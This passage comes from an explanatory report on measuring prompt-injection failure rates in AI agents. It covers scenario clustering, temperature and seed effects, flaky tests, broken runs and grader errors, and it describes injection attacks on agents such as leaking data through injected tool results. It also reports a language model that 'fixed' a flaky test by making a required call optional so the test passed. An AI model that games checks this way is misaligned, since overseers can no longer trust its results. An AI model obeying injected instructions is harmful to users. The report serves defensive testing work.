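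The cause of a failure can also cluster. Anthropic repeated the coding test for the system card of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, this time with a classifier that hands requests resembling cyberattacks to Opus 4.8. For Opus 5 the success rate rose to 2.68%, in 27 of 40 scenarios, and the older model answered 57% of the requests. (The card also corrects an error in earlier ones, where runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking. The rows above are not among them.)

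Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those are treated as independent runs, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.81%. But the card doesn't give the number of scenarios they came from, and if there were ten, the bound from counting scenarios would be 26%. The 369 requests also aren't a random sample of the attacks, because they are the ones the classifier rated harmless enough to let through.

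### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 model card

A report can confuse the two units even when its counts are exact. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a chat model from 2023. According to the card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%.

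Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so graders scored 1,640 responses, but the published figure of 4 is a count of prompts. Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, which mixes the two units. If one harmful response in five was enough to flag a prompt, the 4 flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22% per response. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive responses, and that nobody can calculate it from the card.

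The card does contain a hint about $\rho$, noting that the attack disrupted the model in about half of the samples for one of the flagged prompts. A harmful response to that prompt is therefore much stronger evidence about the next response to it than about responses to the other 327 prompts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found none that reported the correlation between results.

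### Dividing a fixed number of runs

If the scenarios already exist and the tester wants the average failure rate over all similar scenarios, the best plan is to run as many as possible, once each. The next table gives the upper bound for 720 clean runs divided in four ways.

| Design | $\rho$ = 0 | $\rho$ = 0.6 | $\rho$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
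| 144 scenarios, 5 runs each | 0.42% | 1.05% | 2.06% |
| 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.42% | 1.71% | 4.08% |
| 8 scenarios, 90 runs each | 0.42% | 9.5% | 31% |

With one run per scenario the bound doesn't depend on $\rho$, so the tester has nothing to assume about it.

Good scenarios take work, however. If a new scenario costs as much as $c$ runs, the total cost is $M(c+m)$, and the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest variance for the money is

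$$m^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the ideal number of runs per scenario is about 8 at a $\rho$ of 0.6 and 30 at a $\rho$ of 0.1. The Trajectory Labs test used ten runs per scenario, which would be ideal at a $\rho$ of 0.6 if each scenario cost as much as 150 runs. That cost is plausible for environments that people build by hand.

When the tester runs out of scenarios, rewording the existing ones can be more useful than repeating them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to divide a budget of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The best plan used every question before adding new wordings of the prompt, and had roughly half the error of simpler plans. In an injection test,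 the tester could similarly reword the hidden instruction or the user's request. Reworded versions of a scenario will still resemble each other, so the tester should count them as one cluster when calculating a cautious bound.

Some methods give more runs to the items whose results vary most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between covering more tasks and repeating selected ones. The method was tested on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. In 15 of them, its intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, and random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match it.

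Giving more runs to the scenarios whose results vary most is less promising for rare failures, because the tester first has to find out which scenarios those are. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise in a small pilot can make such an allocation worse than an equal split. A pilot on a good agent will probably contain no failures. Every scenario then appears to have no variance, including the few where the agent is weak, so the tester has no reason to prefer one over another.

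Testers still need some repeat runs, because with one run per scenario they can't estimate $\rho$ or tell an agent with one serious weakness from one that is slightly unreliable everywhere. If an agent fails a scenario 5% of the time, it takes 14 runs to have an even chance of seeing a failure, and 59 to have a 95% chance. A sensible compromise is to spread the planned runs thinly over many scenarios, then repeat any scenario the agent fails another 50 or 100 times. The tester should use these extra runs only to measure how often the injection works again, and leave them out of the average because they all come from scenarios where the agent has already failed.

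## Whether fixing temperature and seed makes the test invalid

Repeating a scenario is only useful if the runs can turn out differently, but testers often try to prevent variation so that others can reproduce their results. They set the temperature to 0 or use the same random seed every time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, compares 13 models on AgentDojo, all at temperature 0. Fixing these settings can hide the failures that the tester is looking for.

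### How temperature and seed work

A model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores $z_i$, which the software converts using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature widens the differences between token scores, which makes the most likely token even more likely. Raising it has the opposite effect. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent choosing between four actions. At temperature 1, it looks up the order with a probability of 63.7% and denies the request with a probability of 1.9%. At 0.5, these probabilities are 86.9% and 0.1%, and at 2 they are 45.3% and 7.9%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

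At any other temperature, the software needs a random number to pick each token. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws in the same order. If the probabilities are also the same at every step, the model writes the same text.

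### An agent that obeys 10% of the time and never fails the test

Suppose an agent has read an injected instruction, and its next token decides whether it obeys or carries on with the user's task. If it obeys with probability $q$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it obeys with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/T}}$$

| Temperature | Agent that obeys 1% of the time at temperature 1 | 10% | 60% |
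|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 25% | 55% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the agent in the 10% column ignores the injection every time, whether the tester runs it 720 times or a million. At temperature 1, its chance of completing 720 runs without a failure would be about one in $10^{33}$. Lowering the temperature hides rare failures more than common ones, because halving the temperature roughly squares a small probability.

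Temperature 0 can also make an agent look worse, as the last column shows. It doesn't reliably produce the agent's most common behavior, because the software picks the most likely token at each step rather than the most likely outcome. Suppose the agent starts its reply in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and obeys the injection only after the first. At temperature 1 it ignores the injection 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always obeys.

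### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

A model on a server can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

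A request can get slightly different scores from a model depending on how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up the additions that produce the scores. A common explanation used to be that the GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, because the operations that compute the scores normally add in the same order whenever they get the same batch.

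Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

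This leftover variation can't replace sampling. Rounding can change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so at temperature 1 the model would pick "Queens" and "New" about equally often at that point. At temperature 0 the split was 992 to 8, which reflects the load on the server, not the model's probabilities. In the 10% example, the odds against obeying are nine to one, and rounding errors are far too small to change the choice. Runs made at the same moment may also share the same load, in which case they aren't independent.

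The output can also change when the server reuses stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports this even when every request ran alone, so the batch could not vary. The reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the order of the additions. Agents are especially prone to this because they resend a growing conversation at every step. A different GPU or software version can also change the scores, even with batch-invariant routines.

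Agent tests can vary between runs even at temperature 0. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) ran all its injections at that setting, and one scenario still took a different number of steps in two runs. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found much more variation. Three hosted models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged whether each of 150 proposed actions should go ahead, five times per action at temperature 0. Repeated judgments of the same action agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Jing doesn't identify the cause. That is a lot of disagreement for rounding errors to produce, and some services may accept the temperature setting without fully applying it.

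Other services do not accept a temperature of 0. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, ran their open models at temperature 0 but had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna at the provider's default. GPT-5.6 Sol is the model that Trajectory Labs tested in Codex.

### What batch-invariant serving costs

Batch-invariant serving used to be slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's own trial, a job that took 26 seconds with standard settings took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some tuning. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang adopted the approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing deterministic output could cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. It suggests that this loss is one reason people use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification.

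Newer systems have reduced the slowdown from deterministic serving. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster routines and controls the shape of the batches they receive, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant serving. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of routine. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

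A tester who runs an open model can therefore now get exact repeatability with little overhead, while someone who tests a hosted product depends on the vendor for it. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but describe repeatability as best-effort, because the systems behind them can change.

Batch invariance also works at temperatures above 0. With the same seed and input, the server makes the same draws from the same probabilities and returns the same text, so a tester no longer has to choose temperature 0 to get a run that somebody else can repeat.

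### Variation from outside the model

An agent's behavior also depends on things that sampling settings don't control. Hydari and Iqbal list databases, web pages, files, clocks, other people's replies and stored memories, as well as timeouts and retries in the harness. Even on a deterministic server, a changed timestamp in a tool result can make two runs diverge.

To repeat a run exactly, the tester has to freeze all of this with snapshots or replayed tool results. The tester should remove any variation caused by faults in the test environment anyway, but the rest is part of normal use. An agent might ignore the comment in the vendor checklist when the database lists five vendors but obey it when a longer list pushes the user's request further back. If the tester freezes the list at five vendors, the result applies only to a list of that length. Deliberately varying such details, and recording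 them, produces new scenarios instead of copies of one.

### What refusal experiments found

Most experiments on temperature and safety test whether a model refuses when a user directly asks for something harmful. They involve no injected instructions or tools, so their numbers don't carry over to agents, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the settings.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five seeds, producing 70,080 responses in total. Another language model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the four models, the five responses to a request did not all receive the same grade for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Five responses are too few to catch most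 rare departures from a model's usual behavior. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, there is only a 41% chance that five responses will include both.

Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the grader, which ran at its own default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 7B had mixed verdicts on 81 requests at temperature 0, and on at least 9 of them it gave exactly the same response all five times. Its wording varied on 82.4% of requests, while the verdicts varied on only 9.2%.

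Larsen also measured how often a single response matches the majority verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 92.5% of the time with all temperatures pooled, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes from this that one sample per request is enough at temperature 0. One sample is enough to predict the majority verdict at that temperature, but that verdict may differ from the one at the temperature people use. The majority verdict is also the wrong measure for injection, because an agent that obeys an injection 10% of the time has a majority verdict of "pass".

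In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater sampled a small Gemma model 100 times per prompt at each of three temperatures. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater interprets the failures at temperature 0 as a sign that the model is unpredictable even at that setting. The 5.5% alone doesn't show this, because a deterministic model that always failed on the same 5.5% of prompts would have the same failure rate. The second part of the study, which covered four models and about 225 prompts, provides better evidence, because some prompts that looked safe after three samples led to failures when Broadwater took more, including at temperature 0.

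Failures rose with temperature in Broadwater's study, but in Larsen's the rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent rather than safer. So a tester can't measure at temperature 0 and apply a standard correction for other temperatures.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that sampling settings can change the risk of at least one success without changing the average success rate. They tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, taking 49 responses to each prompt per combination. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures,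 some prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough for a success in 49 attempts.

The two-token model produces the same pattern. If an agent obeys injected instructions 10% of the time at temperature 1 in nine scenarios and 60% of the time in a tenth, lowering the temperature to 0 reduces the average failure rate modestly, from 15% to 10%. The share of scenarios with at least one failure in ten runs falls much more, from 69% to 10%.

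### Injection tests at more than one temperature

A few studies have tested injected text at different temperatures. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) planted malicious instructions in an agent's memory and tested three models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The attack succeeded every time, or nearly every time, at each temperature. This shows that the attack doesn't depend on temperature 0, but because it almost always worked, the result can't show how temperature affects an agent that usually resists.

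*The Injection Paradox* (2026) measured how often models recommended a brand when the documents they retrieved contained injected text. Results at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 differed by at most 8 percentage points. The largest difference, 40% against 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from 100 runs at each temperature, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points in the same direction to 6 points in the opposite direction. The study describes its results as robust to temperature, which is true of the general pattern, but it could not have detected a change from 0% to 1%.

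*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test in which an agent deals with a simulated user, varied only the user's temperature. Attacks succeeded in 28.4%, 28.1% and 27.0% of runs at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, with 1,575 runs at each. But in one of the test's domains, the agent's pass rate rose by 15 percentage points from the lowest temperature to the highest, a change the overall average doesn't show.

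None of these three studies compares a resistant agent at temperature 0 with the same agent at the temperature its users get. That comparison would not be hard to make, since an agent that fails 0.5% of the time at the normal temperature would very probably fail at least once in about 600 runs.

### The case against fixed settings

Chouldechova and colleagues treat temperature as part of the system under test, along with the model and its instructions. On this view, an agent at temperature 0 and the same agent at temperature 1 are two systems with two failure rates, and measuring one rate more precisely doesn't give the other. They compare treating the two rates as interchangeable to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) criticizes most papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own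 rules) for neither fixing nor reporting the temperature, which leaves readers unable to compare their success rates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) takes repeated samples at 0.8, its software's default, and avoids basing a safety assessment on deterministic output alone.

If everything else is also fixed, each run that reuses a seed is a copy of the first, so 720 runs with the same seed have an effective sample size of one. An agent that obeys an injection 10% of the time will pass all 720 runs with 90% probability and fail all 720 with 10% probability. If it passes, the tester would report an upper bound of 0.415% for an agent whose real failure rate is 24 times as high.

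This objection applies only to repeating a seed. A tester who uses seeds 1 to 720 once each and records them gets runs that are practically independent, and can still replay any of them if the server allows it.

### The case for control

Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for diagnosis. When an agent starts to fail after an update, the cause could be the model, the instructions, the tool descriptions or the code that reads the model's output. If repeated runs are identical, the tester can change these one at a time and see which change brings the failure back. Investigators can also try to replay a real incident if somebody logged the settings and tool results. *From Storage to Steering* similarly used temperature 0 for its main runs to compare the agent's steps with and without the attack.

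Shared seeds can also help compare two versions of an agent. Suppose the old version obeys an injection 10% of the time and the new one 5%, and whether each obeys depends on one token. If both versions use the same random draw, the new one fails only when the old one does, and the comparison needs about a third as many runs as with separate draws. The saving will usually be much smaller for real agents, because once the two versions' outputs differ by a single token, later draws apply to different choices and the runs are no longer paired.

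Temperature 0 is less useful for this comparison. In the two-token model, both versions always pass at temperature 0, so the test can't detect an update that cuts the failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, or one that raises it from 0.1% to 10%.

Some products run at temperature 0, and for them it is the right setting. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they make verdicts more consistent. But a consistent product can still be unsafe, since an injection that works once against it will probably work almost every time. Testers of these products should make only a few repeat runs, to check that the results are stable, and use the remaining runs for new scenarios.

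### Which claims each setting supports

To measure how often a product resists injections, the tester should run it at the settings its users get, with a new seed for every run. Running the product itself, as Trajectory Labs did with Claude Code and Codex, is usually the easiest way to get those settings right.

The table shows what 720 clean runs, ten on each of 72 scenarios, would establish under different settings. The last column gives the cautious bound, which counts scenarios instead of runs.

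| Settings in the test | Upper bound on the product's average failure rate, these 72 scenarios | Similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Same temperature as the product, new seed for every run | 0.415% | 4.08% |
| Same temperature as the product, each scenario's seed reused for all ten runs | 4.08% | 4.08% |
| Temperature 0, and so does the product, with exactly repeatable runs | 0% | 4.08% |
| Temperature 0, but the product runs at a higher one | None | None |

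In the second row, the 720 runs contain only 72 different observations. The 0% in the third row needs no statistics because one run of each scenario is enough to establish it, but it holds only while everything the model reads stays exactly the same. On an ordinary server, rounding varies with the load, so one run per scenario no longer guarantees the result. In the last row, the test can still find scenarios where the agent fails at temperature 0, and those failures deserve attention at any setting. If it finds none, that does not put an upper limit on the product's failure rate.

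## Flaky tests, broken runs and grading errors

A *flaky test* passes on one run and fails on the next even though the code hasn't changed. Software engineers usually treat this as a fault to remove. Some of their experience applies to injection tests, which can break in the same ways as any other test. But their most common remedy, rerunning the test until it passes, would hide most of the failures that an injection test is meant to detect.

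### Why ordinary tests are flaky

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, searched the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for code changes that repaired flaky tests. They read 201 of these changes, from 51 projects, and could classify the cause in 161. In 74 of the 161 (46%), the test didn't wait properly for something it had started. One test gave a server two seconds to respond and failed whenever the server took longer. In another 32 (20%), threads of a program interfered with each other. In 19 (12%), the result depended on the order of the tests, because one test changed a file or variable that a later test relied on.

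In *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (2021), Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and grouped the causes of flaky tests by whether they lie inside a test, between tests or outside them. The share of flaky tests attributed to each cause varies widely between studies, partly because researchers find only the causes that their method can reveal. At Microsoft, where a tool reran failed tests in their original order, none of the 134 repairs studied concerned order dependence. Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 200 times in the original order and 200 times in random order, and order dependence accounted for 59% of the 7,571 flaky tests they found. In machine-learning projects, 60% of flaky tests came from randomness in the algorithms, which is the closest parallel to an agent's sampling.

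### Rerun, quarantine or fix

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and that 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Developers could mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Another tool quarantined the flakiest tests, so they no longer had to pass before a release, and filed a bug report for each. Micco admits that quarantine "could easily mask a real race condition" or another bug.

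Fixing the cause of a flaky test takes more work. Luo and colleagues found that developers repaired 74% of order-dependent tests by cleaning up the shared state between tests. About a quarter of all the fixes changed the program instead of only the test, and 94% of those repaired a real bug that the flaky test had exposed.

Language models now do some of this repair work. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that runs a flaky test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and then prompts a model for a fix. It repaired 47.6% of the tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of its fixes. In one example, a model given only the test code stopped a test from being flaky by making a required call optional, so the test would have passed even if the program never made the call. A tester can hide failures in an injection test in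 the same way, by loosening the grader until it passes them.

### Why retries hide an agent's failures

If a test passes whenever any of three runs passes, an agent with failure rate $p$ fails it with probability $p^3$. An agent that obeys an injection 30% of the time therefore passes 97.3% of the time. If an agent passes all 299 tests in a 299-run plan under this rule, the tester can conclude only that $p^3$ is below 1%, so the upper bound on $p$ is 21.5%.

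Passing a test if it succeeds on a retry makes some sense for ordinary software, where developers expect a broken program to fail every time and attribute an occasional failure to noise. It doesn't suit injection tests, because an agent that resists on the second attempt has already done the harm on the first, such as emailing someone's bank details.

Quarantining scenarios with inconsistent results is just as misleading. In the earlier example, all of agent A's failures come from one scenario in ten, so removing those inconsistent scenarios cuts its measured failure rate from 5% to zero.

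Bhardwaj argues that engineers should treat variation between runs as a feature of agents, not a defect of the test. That is right about variation from the model's sampling, but a slow server or a dirty database can also change the result. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that when an agent fails a test, developers may be unable to tell whether a genuine defect, the sampling or the environment caused it. In an injection test, a failure caused by sampling is a genuine defect, because users can get the same failure, so the tester only needs to separate out failures caused by the environment.

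| Cause of variation | Part of the failure rate? | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sampling, including rounding differences on the server | Yes | Results differ although the inputs and the version are the same | Keep every result |
| Timeout | No, unless users face the same limit | The log ends at the time limit | Look for a completed attack, then treat the run as broken |
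| Tool fault | No | Error codes; the honest task also fails without an injection | The same, and repair the tool |
| Leftover state | No | Compare the environment before each run; change the order of the runs | Reset everything and repeat the affected runs |
| Injection never read | No | Search the model's input for the injected text | Replace the run, or redesign the scenario |
| Silent model update | No | Record the version; repeat a few control scenarios throughout the test | Start again with the new version |

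Control scenarios for detecting an update should be ones the agent fails about half the time, because a scenario it always passes may give the same results before and after a change.

### Injections that the agent never reads

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* shows how much injections can distort a result when the agent never reads them. It tested GPT-4o-mini with the injection in each of the first five tool results in turn, using 20 scenarios per position. The agent often finished before reaching the later positions.

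| Tool result with the injection | Failures in 20 runs | Runs that reached the injection | Failure rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Between the first position and the second, the failure rate over all runs falls from 60% to 20%, but most of that drop comes from runs that never reached the injection. At the fifth position, no failures in 20 runs would give an upper bound of 13.9%. The real evidence is one resisted injection, which gives an upper bound of 95%. (The tasks needed only three tools, so an injection in the fifth result was always likely to go unread.)

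The study counted the agent's steps to judge whether it had reached the injection. This method can fail when the agent calls tools out of the expected order, as in one scenario where it called the third tool first. Searching the logged input for the injected text is more reliable. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records for each run whether the injected content reached the model.

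### The hackmyclaw experiment

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test with serious order dependence. Irarrázaval set up hackmyclaw.com, where anyone could email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file's contents. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

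The upper bound would be 0.05% if these were 6,000 independent runs, but Fiu at first read the emails in batches. When a batch opened with obvious attacks, Fiu became more suspicious of everything after them, so a clever attack might fail only because a crude one came first. Parry and colleagues call a software test *brittle* if it passes only after certain other tests have run. Some of the emails Fiu resisted may have been brittle in this sense, and we can't tell which from the results.

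Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. This removes earlier emails from the model's input but doesn't clear the agent's memory. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". The post doesn't mention resetting the memory or say how many emails Fiu read after the change, a number needed to calculate a bound.

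An ordinary mailbox might contain one injection among hundreds of harmless messages, and an agent reading it has no reason to suspect that it is in a contest. The experiment is decent evidence that Opus 4.6 resists crude attacks when it expects them, but much weaker evidence that an unsuspecting agent would resist a single good one.

To prevent order dependence, the tester should reset the agent's memory, files and accounts before every run. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) created new containers (isolated copies of the environment) for each of its 1,200 runs. Its reviewers also recorded whether the agent warned the user about the injection, which can reveal order dependence even when no run fails. If an agent warns users more often late in a batch than when it gets the same scenario alone, earlier runs are affecting later ones.

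### Rules for broken runs

Testers have to decide what to do with broken runs before the test starts. If they decide afterwards, they will be tempted to find a technical fault in every run that went badly. These rules cover most cases:

1. Look for a failure first. If the agent carried out the injected instruction, the run is a failure, even if a tool crashed a second later.
2. Call a run broken only on evidence that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as an error code or missing injected text.
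3. Replace each broken run with a new run of the same scenario. If more than a set share of runs break, say 5%, stop and repair the test.
4. If the grader crashes, grade the saved log again instead of running the agent again.
5. Publish the number of broken runs for each cause and scenario.

Replacing a run is harmless if it broke before the agent read the injection, because the agent's response can't have caused the fault. Replacing a run that broke later can bias the result. Suppose an agent would obey 2% of injections if it had enough time, but obeying takes extra steps, so half of those runs time out first. Only 1% of the other runs time out. If the tester drops all the timeouts, the measured failure rate is about 1%, half the true rate.

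Strict definitions of a successful attack make this worse. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, one attack counted as successful only if it both opened a connection to the attacker's machine and read secrets through it. Under such a rule, a run that times out between the two steps counts as a pass, even though the agent had already opened the connection.

The cautious solution is to count a run as a failure if it broke after the agent read the injection. The table shows how this changes the upper bound when 720 runs contain no recorded failures.

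| Runs broken after the agent read the injection | Upper bound if dropped | Upper bound if counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.415% | 0.415% |
| 1 | 0.416% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 0.417% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.421% | 2.34% |

The bound in the last column is pessimistic, since most timeouts have nothing to do with the attack, but it holds regardless of why the runs broke. With ten broken runs, the tester would gain far more by fixing the environment than by adding a few hundred more runs.

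Under a zero-failure plan, this rule means a single late timeout fails the agent. A tester who expects one or two timeouts can plan in advance for 473 runs with one failure allowed, or 628 with two. The conclusion then holds even if every broken run was a real failure.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss real failures and can also raise false alarms. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of real passes that it marks as failures. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the grader reports failures at the rate

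$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Their formula looks different because they measure the share of correct answers and use *specificity*, which is $1-f$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator.

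If a grader misses some failures, the test needs more runs. For example, if a grader catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, an agent that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time. The 299-run plan then needs 373 runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 720 clean runs rises from 0.415% to 0.52%.

Extra runs can compensate for failures the grader misses only if it would catch some failures of every kind. Suppose it checks outgoing emails but not web requests, and the agent leaks data only through web requests. The grader's sensitivity for this agent is zero, even if it was high for other agents, and no number of runs will reveal the problem.

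False alarms do more damage to a zero-failure plan. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that never fails has a 74% chance of passing 299 runs. With a rate of 1%, its chance drops to 5%, the same as for an agent with a true failure rate of 1% and a perfect grader. Using 2,995 runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% requires a false-alarm rate far below 0.1%, which is hard for a language model reading long logs to achieve.

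The simplest remedy is to have people check every run that the grader flags. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the grader would wrongly flag about seven runs in 720. Since people will remove these false alarms, the tester can make the grader more sensitive by setting it to flag anything doubtful. The tester has to commit to this check beforehand and apply the same written definition of failure to every flagged run.

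The Rogan-Gladen correction is less helpful when failures are rare. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% flags 12 of 720 runs, and the tester estimated its false-alarm rate at 1% from 200 runs known to be passes. The corrected failure rate is 0.84%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. About two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, which Lee and colleagues' confidence interval takes into account. If the grader flags only five runs, the corrected rate is negative. The correction works better when failures are more common, as with Codex in Full Access mode, which failed 19% of its runs.

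### How to audit a grader

Comparing two graders is an easy first check for grading errors. Ying and colleagues graded the same 14,560 injection runs with a set of fixed rules and with a language model. The totals were close, with 819 complete successes for the attacker under the rules and 772 under the model. But for attacks that disguised the instruction in plain text, the success rate was 13.6% under the rules and 9.1% under the model. The counts also differed for partial compliance, such as calling the right tool with the wrong account number, with 298 cases under the rules and 1,060 under the model. The tester has to decide before the test whether these cases count as failures.

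Agreement between two graders doesn't show that either is right, so an audit needs runs that people have labeled without seeing the grader's answer. Checking a random sample of the runs graded as passes isn't enough when failures are rare. If a person reads 100 of 720 such runs and finds no missed failure, there could still be as many as 19 among the 720. Reading all of them is tedious but possible, and the reviewers for *I Think, Therefore I Attack* read all 1,200 of theirs.

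Otherwise, the tester can measure the grader's sensitivity on known failures from a weaker agent or on logs with staged failures. Suppose the grader catches all 50 known failures in this audit. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the audit and the test gives a sensitivity of at least 92.9% and an upper bound of 0.55% on the agent's failure rate after 720 clean runs. If the grader catches only 40 of the 50, the bound is 0.77%.

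Runs without an injection measure false alarms. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks through web pages, made 120 such runs and recorded no false alarms. That was enough for a study whose attacks succeeded almost 90% of the time, but a zero-failure plan would need more, because 120 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Controls should also include runs in which the agent quotes the injection to warn the user, because a careless grader may mistake the warning for obedience.

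An audit of a grader on one agent may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared graders on two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, $s - f$ was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where zero means the verdicts are worthless. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse the result of a comparison between them.

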